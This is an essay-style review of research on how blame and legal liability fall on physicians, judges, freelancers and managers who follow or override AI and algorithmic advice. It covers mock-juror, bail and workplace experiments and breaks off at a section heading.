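Physicians describe the fears in these models. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, one physician asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" The physicians disagreed about whether they, their institution or the developer would be liable for an AI's error. One expected the doctor to be at fault in the end, because the doctor is supposed to oversee the AI. Others worried about disagreeing with the AI, for example if it flagged a patient as a suicide risk and the psychiatrist formed a different view by talking to the patient.

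Radiologists also worry about liability. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. In a European survey, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for an AI's error, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images, which creates the kind of record that Dai and Singh's physician wants to avoid.

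The fear of liability has some basis in law. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts hold the human professional responsible when an AI only assists. Some commentators expect that physicians could also become liable for ignoring an AI once its use is part of standard care.

None of this has kept physicians away from AI in general, as over 80% of those in the American Medical Association's 2026 survey used it professionally. But that figure covers any professional use, while the models concern individual decisions. It would include a doctor who has an AI draft her notes but never asks it about a treatment, and one who consults it about 90 routine patients but avoids it for the 10 she is unsure about. Dai and Singh's model predicts the second doctor's behavior, so a high rate of use doesn't count against it.

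The survey makes it implausible that fear of liability keeps most physicians from using AI at all. To find out whether physicians avoid AI in risky cases, researchers would need to know, for each patient, whether the physician could have consulted an AI, how sure she was beforehand, and whether she consulted it. To attribute any avoidance to liability, they would also need to see her use of AI change when her liability changed, since she might avoid AI on difficult cases because it performs badly on them.

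### How jurors judge a physician who disagrees with AI

Whether physicians are right to fear liability depends partly on juries. Few courts have heard malpractice cases involving AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as mock jurors, reading and judging hypothetical cases.

For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited about 2,000 US adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each participant read one of four versions of a case about a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI recommended either the standard dose of a drug or five times that dose, and the physician either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher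 rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts instead of lay juries.

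| AI's advice and physician's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| High dose, followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

These results give little support to legal scholars' worry that physicians would increase their liability by following unusual advice from an AI. In 2020, participants rated the physician who followed the AI's advice to give the high dose as slightly more reasonable than the one who rejected it and gave standard care. In the later samples, the two ratings were statistically equivalent. Every group gave its lowest average rating to the physician who rejected the AI's advice when that advice was standard care, although among German adults this rating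 was close to those for the high-dose cases.

The gap in ratings between following and rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points among US adults in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. The ratings are also hard to translate into verdicts. Only one average is below the scale's midpoint of 4, so participants often considered even rejecting standard advice to be within a reasonable physician's discretion.

Hindsight may explain part of the result. The patient always came to harm, so a physician who rejected the AI's advice had rejected the better option, while one who followed it had made the same mistake as the AI. Participants may have been reacting to this rather than to disobedience itself. Every physician in the experiment also received advice from an AI, so the ratings can't be used to tell whether physicians would be blamed less without it.

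Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues gave 1,334 US adults a case in which a radiologist, working with or without AI, missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, published by AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI, reports that 50.0% of participants held the radiologist liable when the AI had also missed the bleed, compared with 72.9% when the AI had flagged it. For lung cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%. According to *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Cheng and Shroff, 2025), an AI that made the same mistake as the radiologist gave her no more protection than using no AI.

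Having consulted an AI can therefore hurt a radiologist who has already missed something, and it doesn't help her. But the AI may also keep her from missing it. Suppose she would miss 100 bleeds working alone, and jurors would hold her liable for half of them. An AI flags 80 of the 100. The 20 that both miss lead to 10 verdicts against her, and the 80 flagged ones lead to another 58 if she dismisses every flag. That makes 68 verdicts, compared with 50 without the AI. The total falls below 50 if she acts on at least 26 of the 80 flags.

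With these invented numbers, using the AI lowers a radiologist's legal risk unless she relies mostly on her own judgment instead of the flags. The example leaves out the harm from false alarms. A radiologist who acts on every flag to protect herself will order follow-up tests for healthy patients.

Participants were less likely to blame the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rates. When they learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, the share who held the radiologist liable for missing the bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, the share who sided with the patient fell from half to a third after participants learned how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan.

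How the radiologist works with the AI also affects blame. Bernstein and colleagues gave 282 people a case in which an AI correctly flagged a brain bleed but the radiologist missed it. In one version, she read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, she read it before and after. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of participants sided against the radiologist who read the scan once, compared with 53% for the one who read it twice.

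If radiologists read every scan independently before seeing the AI's result, the AI can still help catch errors, but an organisation that bought it to save time gives up most of the time it could save. In an interview with AJMC (2026), a managed care journal, Bernstein described the choice as a trade-off between reading time and legal liability. AJMC also noted in its news report that it is unclear whether reading twice protects a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality as well.

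### When jurors cannot blame the AI

Participants in the radiology experiments judged only the radiologist. In a lawsuit, a jury may have to divide fault among several parties, but the AI can't be one of them because it is not a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested what happens to the fault people would otherwise assign to the AI.

The researchers recruited 199 US adults and gave each of them two of four cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that supplied it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that the AI could not be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. The researchers call the supplier the "deployer", but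 it is closer to the vendor in the insurance example.

Of the 190 participants who passed the checks on both cases, 36% put some fault on the AI in at least one case. One of them, judging the leaked manuscript case, in which an author's editor had given unpublished work to an AI, first put 10% of the fault on the author, 40% on the AI company, 35% on the editor and 15% on the AI. With the AI off the list, the participant raised the author's share to 25% and the editor's to 45%, but lowered the company's to 30%.

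How often this happens depends on where the AI's share should go. If the company should take all of it, 71 of 97 answers (73%) gave some of it to the victim or the user instead. If the remaining parties should keep their original proportions, 26 of 95 answers (27%) gave the company less than its share. The second figure is better evidence of a shift in opinion, because the first also counts people who only scaled up their original answer. Even the second may be too high, because nobody divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list, and some of the changes could be ordinary inconsistency.

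Nguyen and colleagues connect this to the "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for how the nearest human operator can absorb too much of the responsibility for an automated system's failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and in Elish's comparison the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system. The experiment fits this idea only in part, because fault moved to victims almost as often as to users. By the first measure, the victim's share of the fault grew in 40 answers and the user's in 48.

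### Loan officers, judges and selfish choices

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* comes closer to the situation Elish's idea concerns, in which people work with automated systems. It reports four experiments about bank loans, with 1,801 participants in total. In each, it was unclear which member of a two-member team had caused a mistake. Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between an employee and a teammate, who was either another employee or an AI.

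Participants in a 602-person experiment assigned an employee about 65% of the responsibility for a filing error when the employee's teammate was an AI, and about 54% when it was a person. The result was similar when the team had falsified clients' financial information, so the severity of the mistake made little difference. Participants also took more responsibility with an AI teammate when they imagined being the employee. For a complaint about discriminatory lending, they assigned themselves 56% with an AI teammate and 45% with a human one.

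The researchers propose that people hold the person beside an AI responsible because they see the AI as less free to choose. In the experiment that measured perceived autonomy, those ratings statistically accounted for 5.3 points of the 12.2-point rise in responsibility. Neither beliefs about whether the AI had a mind nor a sense of threat to the employee's own worth accounted for the effect. However, the slider had only two ends, so participants couldn't blame the bank, the vendor or the manager who had set up the team. The experiments therefore don't show that the employee would take this much blame if participants could also blame those parties.

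Public officials may be blamed differently. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy asked US adults about a judge who grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian while driving drunk. The judge decides alone or with advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and follows or overrides any advice given. Ethicists had feared that judges could avoid blame by following an algorithm and would attract extra blame for overriding it. That belief may influence real bail decisions.

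The first experiment, with 2,765 people, did not support either fear. Participants blamed a judge more for following the algorithm (by 9% of the scale) or overriding it (by 6%) than for deciding alone. The difference between following and overriding was not significant, and an algorithm's advice had much the same effect as a probation officer's. In a second experiment with 1,423 people, neither increase was statistically significant. Some participants appeared to blame the judge who followed the algorithm for giving up the judge's own decision. When the judge overrode it, people with the most trust in experts assigned about 33% more blame than those with the least.

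These participants all gave only opinions, but *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) used real money. People first chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity, some after reading advice from an AI or a person. Then 633 US adults could each spend up to 20 points to punish a choice, and every point they spent took three points from the person who had made it.

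Participants spent an average of 5.4 points on punishing a selfish choice that followed no advice. This fell to 4.3 when advice had encouraged the selfish choice and rose to 6.1 when the person had ignored advice to be generous. Punishment did not depend on whether the advice came from an AI or a human, yet the same participants held a selfish person more responsible for following an AI than for following a human. For the loan experiments, this suggests that people can assign more responsibility to someone who works with an AI without punishing them more. The amounts may not carry over to errors at work, because a selfish choice is not an honest mistake.

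### Why the findings differ

The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. The loan experiments compare an AI with a human colleague, whereas Ozer and colleagues compare a judge who has advice with one who works alone. The blame multiplier depends on the second comparison, where there is little evidence for it. Blame increased slightly or not at all for judges, and did not increase for radiologists whose AI made the same mistake.

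Whether people blame a reviewer for following or overriding an AI also depends on the job. Jurors may treat an AI's medical advice as evidence of what a competent physician would have noticed, so overriding it looks careless if the patient is harmed. People expect a judge to exercise personal judgement, so following an algorithm can look like a failure to do the job. An insurance reviewer might be criticized for either, since a policyholder could ask why she ignored the AI's warning about a missing report, or why she let software refuse a claim.

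In the loan experiments, participants who imagined working with the AI gave themselves 56% of the responsibility, while those who read about someone else in the same position gave that person 64%. Workers may therefore underestimate how much others will blame them, even if they accept more blame than they would with a human colleague. If so, their fear of blame is at least partly justified, and better information would not fully remove it.

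Legal judgements differ from moral ones because jurors answer narrower questions. A mock juror decides whether the radiologist took reasonable care, and evidence that she read the scan twice is directly relevant. The loan experiments asked who was responsible without giving any such evidence, so participants had to rely on general ideas about people and machines. On the separate question of who should pay, Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work by Lima and others in which people held both the developers and the users of a machine responsible but expected the developers to pay more.

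Physicians are therefore right to expect more legal blame if they override an AI that turns out to have been right. They have less reason to fear following one, at least in the cases researchers have tested. It is less certain whether merely consulting an AI exposes them to liability, and this seems to depend on whether they would act on its output.

### Whether a prior agreement would bind the people who judge

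Participants in these experiments were never told that the parties had agreed beforehand who would be accountable for the AI's errors. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* recommends clear decision rights and suggests that people might assign more of the responsibility to an AI with broad delegated authority, but leaves this to future research.

The effect of an agreement depends on who judges the error. The insurance company controls its own discipline, so it can promise not to punish a reviewer who did the required check, and managers can keep that promise. It can also agree with its vendor on who will pay for a wrong refusal. But the policyholder has signed neither agreement, and a jury would decide fault from the evidence. Colorado's 2026 AI law, for instance, divides liability between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases according to how much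 each was at fault.

The law already protects many employees from part of the cost of an error. Nguyen and colleagues explain that an employer that is liable for an employee's wrongdoing is responsible for the employee's entire share of the fault. In one Pennsylvania case, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court treated the employer as 64% at fault. Physicians are more exposed because patients can sue them as well as their hospitals. A hospital's promise to pay the damages would help, but a jury could still find the physician negligent.

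Jurors also seem reluctant to change their view of fault to suit a rule about payment. In the last part of their experiment, Nguyen and colleagues taught some participants a legal rule under which a small change in the percentages of fault could decide whether the victim received anything, or whether one party had to pay for everyone. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed the threshold that would change the outcome, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not learned such a rule. A pooled analysis found a shift of 3.9 percentage points in the victim's favour. If jurors respond as weakly to a contract, learning that the vendor had agreed to pay would do little to change how much they blamed the reviewer.

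An agreement could still influence jurors through the evidence it produces. The second reading of a scan reduced adverse judgements by 22 percentage points, and information about false alarms reduced them by 24. A company would have similar evidence if it defined a check, gave reviewers time to do it, and recorded both the result and the AI's known error rates. The same records could count against a reviewer who skipped the check, since they would show a jury that she was supposed to do it and didn't.

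## How reliance on AI affects a decision-maker's reputation

The records that prove a reviewer did her check can also show how often she accepts the AI's drafts. If her manager takes a high acceptance rate as a sign that she adds little, she has a reason to avoid the AI even when its drafts are right. Freelance workers used an AI less when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. But concern for reputation can also lead people to follow an algorithm's advice. Judges in Kentucky, for example, became more lenient when the state officially recommended leniency.

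### Freelancers whose AI use was visible

For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, David Almog of Northwestern University hired 450 US freelancers in July 2025 through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. He posted the job under a company name, and all the freelancers had done similar work before.

Each worker labelled 50 blurred images, choosing from 16 categories such as bear, boat and clock. After she chose, she saw the AI's answer. If it differed from hers, she could keep her own or switch to the AI's, but couldn't pick a third. The workers knew that the AI was right 85% of the time and that it sometimes missed images that people find easy.

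The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would get an offer to repeat it for $20. A human resources specialist would score the workers to guide those offers. Almog randomly divided the workers into three groups. For one group, the specialist would see only the share of each worker's final answers that were right. For the other two, the specialist would also see how often each worker had changed her answer after seeing the AI's. One of these two groups also learned that the company had assured the specialist that every candidate had been carefully screened and had a good record.

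All the workers knew that the specialist had instructions to predict who would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI. A worker who wanted the second job therefore had no reason to give up accuracy, unless she thought the specialist would still mark her down for using the AI.

| | AI use hidden | AI use visible | AI use visible, specialist reassured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
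| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% | 55.9% |
| First answer right | 55.3% | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| Final answer right | 79.1% | 76.3% | 76.5% |

In the two visible groups combined, workers switched on 26.2% of images and got 76.4% right. Over 50 images, the average worker took about two fewer recommendations and made between one and two more mistakes. The effect was similar for men and women, for new and experienced freelancers, and from the first images to the last. The paper's November 2025 and March 2026 versions give the same main figures.

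The results don't support the idea that workers in the visible groups were turning down the AI's worse recommendations. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers without getting more of them right, and when they switched, they were right no more often than the hidden group. Almog also simulated the hidden group rejecting a random 14% of the recommendations it had taken. In the simulation, the group's gain from the AI fell from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost exactly the visible groups' gain of 20.3.

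A worker who switched answers every time the AI disagreed would have got about 85% right. The hidden group fell about six points short of that and the visible groups almost nine, so visibility accounts for just under a third of the visible groups' shortfall.

### How large a penalty workers expect

Almog's model of the choice has a simple rule. Suppose p is the worker's confidence in her own answer and κ is the chance that the AI is right. To be as accurate as possible, she should switch whenever p is below κ. If she expects the evaluator to penalise AI use, she switches only when

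p < κ − λ

where λ is the penalty for one more unit of AI use, measured in units of accuracy. For example, with an 85% accurate AI and a penalty of 0.1, the cut-off is 75%. A worker who is 80% sure of her answer keeps it, although switching would raise her chance of being right by five percentage points.

The workers' own behaviour as evaluators gives an idea of how large λ might be. Almog asked 93 workers from the visible groups who had returned for the second job to score 20 real profiles, each showing a worker's accuracy and AI use. Each evaluator would be paired with one of the profiled workers, most likely one she had scored highly, and would earn $0.25 for each answer that worker got right in the second job. She therefore had a financial reason to care only about accuracy.

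On average, the evaluators added one point for each percentage point of accuracy and took off 0.36 points for each percentage point of AI use. A worker who expected a penalty of that size would switch to the AI's answer only when she was less than 49% sure of her own. Of the 70 evaluators whose scores showed a statistically clear response to AI use, 69 penalised it.

The evaluators penalised workers who switched more often, even though they knew that the second job included the AI. The penalty would make sense if the workers had to do that job alone, because among workers with the same final score, those who switched more often had usually started with worse answers. The evaluators had also been evaluated in the same way themselves, and they still penalised others. The workers' fear therefore seems to be more than a misunderstanding that an employer could correct by telling them what their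 colleagues think.

### What workers fear that AI use reveals

Almog also tried to find out what the workers thought heavy AI use would suggest about them. After the task, he offered to leave public feedback on their Upwork profiles and let each worker choose one quality for him to emphasise. He told workers in the visible groups that the feedback would also include whether they had used the AI more or less than average.

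| Quality chosen | AI use not disclosed | AI use disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 57.3% | 48.7% |
| Skill | 30.8% | 25.5% |
| Confidence in own judgement | 11.9% | 25.8% |

Most workers still wanted to look hard-working or skilled, but the share who wanted to look confident in their own judgement more than doubled. In a later questionnaire, returning workers and others from the visible groups rated this confidence as the least important of the three qualities to show employers in general, but the most important to show when working with AI.

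The instructions may have encouraged this shift, because they reminded workers in the visible groups that heavy AI use might concern future employers and suggested that the chosen sentence could help. Workers also had only three qualities to choose from, so the results can't capture other worries. Workers showed discomfort more clearly when Almog, at the request of his university's ethics committee, let them object to disclosure. About 30% objected, and he left AI use out of everyone's feedback.

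Vouching for workers' ability made almost no difference to their behavior when the specialist could see their AI use. It should have helped if they feared that the specialist would mistake AI use for a lack of ability, and Almog expected the reassured group to fall between the group whose AI use was hidden and the group whose use was visible without reassurance. Some workers said the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less. A manager who tells her staff that she already knows how good they are could have the same effect. However, the experiment tested one short message about an evaluator the workers never met, and years of working together might reassure them more.

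People care how their AI use looks partly for reasons other than money. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, found that people disregarded AI advice and performed worse even when others' opinions of them had no effect on their pay. Protecting a reviewer's bonus or job might therefore not fully stop them from avoiding AI.

The Upwork workers expected a penalty each time they used the AI, even when it was right, so a more accurate AI would not remove the penalty. They avoided using the AI, but not because they were risk-averse.

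Almog expects the effect to be larger in workplaces where managers judge people by vaguer standards than accuracy on a single task. But he accepts that heavy AI use could make a worker look adaptable, and an employer who openly rewards it might reverse the effect. Reliance was also unusually easy to measure in his task because each worker committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. An insurance reviewer who starts from the AI's draft has no earlier answer to compare with it.

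### When the state recommends leniency

In a US bail decision, a judge sets the conditions under which an arrested person can go home before trial. If the judge requires money, a defendant who can't pay may stay in jail. Albright (2025) studied how Kentucky's judges responded when the state began to recommend release without payment for some defendants, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

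The algorithm was a checklist, much simpler than a modern AI. A court officer added up points for facts such as a pending case or an earlier conviction, then described the case to a judge by phone. A score of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. The officer could tell the judge the risk level but not the score, and the judge usually decided within minutes.

In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without payment for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk and did not change how officers calculated the score. Judges could still require money if they gave a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

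Albright used about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without payment. Afterwards, this share rose by 15 percentage points compared with high-risk defendants, an increase of about half. But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the increase could have come from judges learning for the first time that a defendant was low risk.

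Albright compared defendants just above and just below each cut-off to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the risk level. A defendant with 13 points is much like one with 14, but after June 2011 only the one with 13 had a recommendation.

| Gap in release without payment, in percentage points | Before the law | After the law | What differed across the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
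| Between moderate and high risk | 6.5 | 12.7 | Risk level, and after the law the recommendation |
| Between low and moderate risk | 7.9 | 9.9 | Risk level only |

The gap between moderate and high risk existed before the law, partly because judges treated the two levels differently and partly because defendants just above the cut-off more often had a felony conviction. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 points due to the recommendation.

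We can estimate from the gap between low and moderate risk how much of this could still come from judges newly hearing the risk level. No recommendation changed at that cut-off, so if judges always respond to the level in the same way, the ratio of the two gaps is the share of cases in which they already used it, about 80% (7.9 / 9.9). In the other 20%, the law could have introduced both the level and the recommendation.

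At the cut-off between moderate and high risk, the risk level itself can account for a gap of at most 8.1 percentage points (the old gap of 6.5 divided by 0.8). A fifth of that is 1.6 points. The recommendation therefore raised release without payment by 4.6 to 6.2 points. Just above the cut-off, judges released only 16% of defendants without payment, so this is an increase of roughly 30% to 40%.

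This range is less certain than it looks, because Albright had under three months of data from before the law and the calculation treats each estimated gap as exact. A separate check supports the result. When people accused of minor offences had no risk factors, a judge learned almost nothing new from the words "low risk". The rate of release without payment in these cases still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

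Judges still required money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it. The American Constitution Society (2018), a US legal organisation, reports that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose by 4 percentage points, from 63% to 67%, but would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. The increase in actual releases was smaller than the increase Albright found, partly because defendants who paid bail were also released.

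### Whether the recommendation protected judges from blame

If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, her mistake is visible, but if she sets bail that the person can't pay, nobody can find out whether he would have behaved well. Albright's model builds on this difference. In the model, the judge weighs the blame she would receive for a bad release against the drawbacks of keeping someone in jail, and she receives less blame if she followed a recommendation.

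Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court or committing a crime if released. If the judge counts the resulting blame as a loss of 10, her expected loss from releasing him is 2. Money bail has a 50% chance of keeping him in jail, which she counts as a loss of 3, so her expected loss from setting bail is 1.5 and she chooses bail. If the recommendation cuts the blame from 10 to 7, her expected loss from releasing him falls to 1.4, and she releases him even though her view of the risk hasn't changed.

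If recommendations only gave judges information about risk, judges who already knew the risk level should not have changed their decisions. Many did, which fits the idea that the recommendation changed how a mistake would affect them. In *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Albright suggests that some of the blame for a bad release may have shifted to the legislature. The paper also cites reports of New York judges who told courtrooms that the law had forced them to release people, and of a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a low bail that departed from the risk assessment.

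However, Albright did not observe how much blame judges received or expected. The paper uses "liability" for the harm a judge suffers from making a mistake, but in the model this harm is to the judge's reputation and involves no legal damages. Judges may also have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or because it was easier than giving a reason. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, describe the broader possibility that people treat a recommendation as the default and are reluctant to depart from it for any of several reasons. Albright's revised abstract also refers more generally to a change in "the cost of certain decisions" and does not mention liability.

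### Judges facing an election

If recommendations protect judges from blame, judges should follow them more when they have more to lose. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail decisions around competitive elections to test whether public scrutiny changes how judges use an algorithm.

Angelova and colleagues use data on 38,953 bail hearings between November 2016 and July 2019. Of the 55 judges, 17 were up for re-election in 2017. The algorithm recommended detention in 20% of cases, but judges released about two thirds of those defendants.

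Just before the election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards. Defendants missed court or committed new offences at almost the same rate as before, so the additional detentions had no clear benefit for public safety. The lack of a clear benefit is somewhat surprising because the same economists found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

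The judges may have wanted to be able to cite the algorithm's recommendation if a release went wrong, but they may also have wanted to look tough on crime. Either motive would lead to more detention when the algorithm recommended it. Cases in which it recommended release would distinguish the two motives. A judge who wanted protection from blame could also follow those recommendations, while one who wanted to look tough would detain more people despite them.

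Whatever their motive, the judges are an example of how people can follow an algorithm more often without clearly better results.

### Managers who could blame their adviser

Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch tested blame more directly in *Managerial advice-taking*. They asked managers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland to imagine running a business that makes walking aids and to forecast its sales for the next year. Each manager received a forecast from an adviser, described as either a marketing expert or an AI, and could adjust it. The researchers deliberately made the forecast poor by using a method that handles growing sales badly.

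A manager whose final forecast missed by more than 10% had to write an explanation to the board. In half of the groups, managers who left the adviser's forecast unchanged were exempt, however wrong it was. Managers in those groups could use the adviser as a scapegoat, but only by accepting its forecast exactly.

| | Average adjustment to the forecast | Average error in the final forecast |
|---|---|---|
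| Human adviser, manager always explains | 5.05% | 16.98% |
| Human adviser, no explanation if unchanged | 2.76% | 18.40% |
| AI adviser, manager always explains | 5.18% | 16.96% |
| AI adviser, no explanation if unchanged | 5.99% | 16.97% |

Managers adjusted a human adviser's poor forecast about half as much when they could avoid explaining themselves by leaving it unchanged. The same option did not reduce their adjustments when the adviser was an AI. They did not trust the human more than the AI or rate the human as more competent, and they treated the two alike when they always had to explain themselves. Aschauer and colleagues suggest that managers doubted their superiors would accept an AI as the one to blame.

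Some managers seemed willing to use an AI as a scapegoat. When managers could blame the AI, those who felt comfortable interacting with it adjusted its forecast by 4.48%, while the others adjusted it by 6.85%. The researchers treated this comfort as a sign that managers saw the AI as socially competent. The more comfortable managers also made larger errors because they corrected less of a bad forecast.

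The evidence for these differences is thin. The researchers excluded managers who failed questions about the instructions, which reduced the sample from 225 to 143 and left only 23 in the group with a human scapegoat. Neither the difference between human and AI advisers nor the effect of social competence is statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers measured social competence by asking managers about it, so something else about those managers could explain their behaviour. Writing 200 characters to an imaginary board is also a mild threat compared with losing a promotion.

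Still, the experiment shows that protecting people from blame can backfire. Managers recognised that the forecast was poor and expected larger adjustments to improve it, yet many corrected less of the error when they could pass the blame to a person. A company that excuses its staff whenever they follow an AI could get the same result, especially if the AI talks to them like a colleague.

### Weak judgement or a sound defence

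Whether following an algorithm harms or protects someone's reputation may depend on what others expect her to do. On Upwork, the AI was optional and each worker gave her own answer first, so switching to the AI's answer showed that she had abandoned her own judgement and could make that judgement look weak. In Kentucky, the law set the expected decision and a judge who departed from it had to give a reason, so a judge could defend following the recommendation. The mock jurors discussed earlier also judged physicians who followed an AI's advice to give standard care more favourably than physicians who rejected it.

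The two groups also faced different risks to their reputations. The freelancers were competing for another job, so they had to look capable, and one wrong label among 50 would hardly matter. A judge already has the job, but a single release can end in a crime that voters remember. People who mainly want to look skilled may try to show that they don't need help, while those who fear blame for a rare disaster may want someone else to be held responsible for the decision.

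An insurance reviewer may want to show that she can decide routine claims without the AI, but want its support when she refuses a large claim, in case the policyholder complains. Her overall rate of AI use could then look normal even if she ignored good AI drafts on routine claims and accepted bad ones on large claims.

This explanation fits the freelancers and the judges, but no study has tested it directly. The two groups differed in their work, their employers, the seriousness of their mistakes and the status of the advice. A better test would give everyone the same task, make their AI use visible, and tell only some of them that following the AI is standard procedure unless they find a reason not to. Such an instruction might not be enough, since managers in the forecasting experiment had official permission to rely on the AI's forecast and still adjusted it.

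### What a company could settle beforehand

None of these studies explicitly assigned accountability. Almog changed what an evaluator could see, and Kentucky's law recommended a decision but didn't make anyone else accountable for it. The elections increased public scrutiny. Aschauer and colleagues came closest by excusing some managers from explaining an error, but they didn't say who would have to explain it instead. The studies therefore can't show that assigning accountability before work begins would be effective, though they can suggest what such an assignment should cover.

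Employers could decide in advance how managers will judge AI use, as well as who will answer for errors. Even if the insurance company promises to answer for mistakes that get past a proper check, a reviewer who accepts 95% of the drafts may still worry that her manager thinks she is unnecessary. The company could evaluate her on whether she did the check and whether her final decisions were right, and ignore her acceptance rate. In Almog's experiment, workers used the AI more and made fewer mistakes when the evaluator saw only their accuracy.

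Hiding the acceptance rate completely could also make it harder to identify reviewers who approve drafts unread. The company could let a separate quality team see the rate and inspect a random sample of files, without sharing the rate with the managers who decide on pay and promotion. Reviewers would need to know about this arrangement in advance and trust the company to keep to it.

The company could also make the AI's draft the official starting point for every claim. A reviewer who accepted a draft after checking it would then be following procedure, and might no longer seem to lack confidence. But the procedure should protect her for checking the draft, whether or not she agrees with it. Otherwise she would be like the managers who had to explain themselves unless they left a bad forecast alone.

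Official backing can also change which decisions people make. Kentucky recommended release for every score below 14, although a cut-off of about 4 would have matched the rate at which judges already released people without payment. The legislature wanted more lenient decisions, and some decisions did become more lenient. If the insurance company backed the AI's refusals but held reviewers solely accountable for claims they paid, it could refuse more claims even if the AI's drafts were no more accurate than before.

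## What happens when reviewers are told they are accountable

A company that wants careful checking can tell its reviewers, before they start, that they will have to answer for their work. In the models described earlier, reviewers check harder when they have more to lose from errors, but experiments with people have had mixed results. Accountability led students in a flight simulator to catch more of an automated aid's mistakes, but it had no significant effect on airline pilots or on people choosing between job applicants. Part of the difference may come from what people have to answer for, who will ask them, and when they learn they are accountable.

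### Answering for the result or for the method

The insurance company could judge its reviewer by whether her decisions turn out to be right (outcome accountability) or by how she reached them (process accountability). If she compares a draft with every document but misreads the plumber's report, she has failed only on outcome. She has failed only on process if she approves a draft unread and it happens to be correct. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) point out in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* that most organisations mix the two.

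Supporters of process accountability argue that punishing people for results they can't control is unfair and mostly rewards luck. Supporters of outcome accountability reply that staff can follow a required process as a ritual, then use it as an excuse when things go wrong. In the claims office, judging the reviewer by results would make them answer for the outdated policy wording, while judging them by method could lead them to complete the checklist for every file without examining the files closely.

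Laboratory evidence mostly favours process accountability. In the experiments that Patil and colleagues review, people who expected to explain their method searched for information more thoroughly, judged probabilities better and were less likely to persist with a failing investment. One proposed reason is that they felt safe as long as they could defend their method, while people who answered for results were under too much stress to think flexibly. Another is that people who are told to be accurate aren't thereby told how to do it.

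The advantage of process accountability also depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) compared it with outcome accountability in three experiments where people had to combine several clues into one judgement. Process accountability worked better on simple tasks, where people could weigh each clue separately, but not on complex ones, where the clues mattered as a pattern. Checking the dates in a draft against those in the file is closer to a simple task, while noticing that several ordinary facts together suggest fraud is closer to a complex one.

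### When accountability improves judgement

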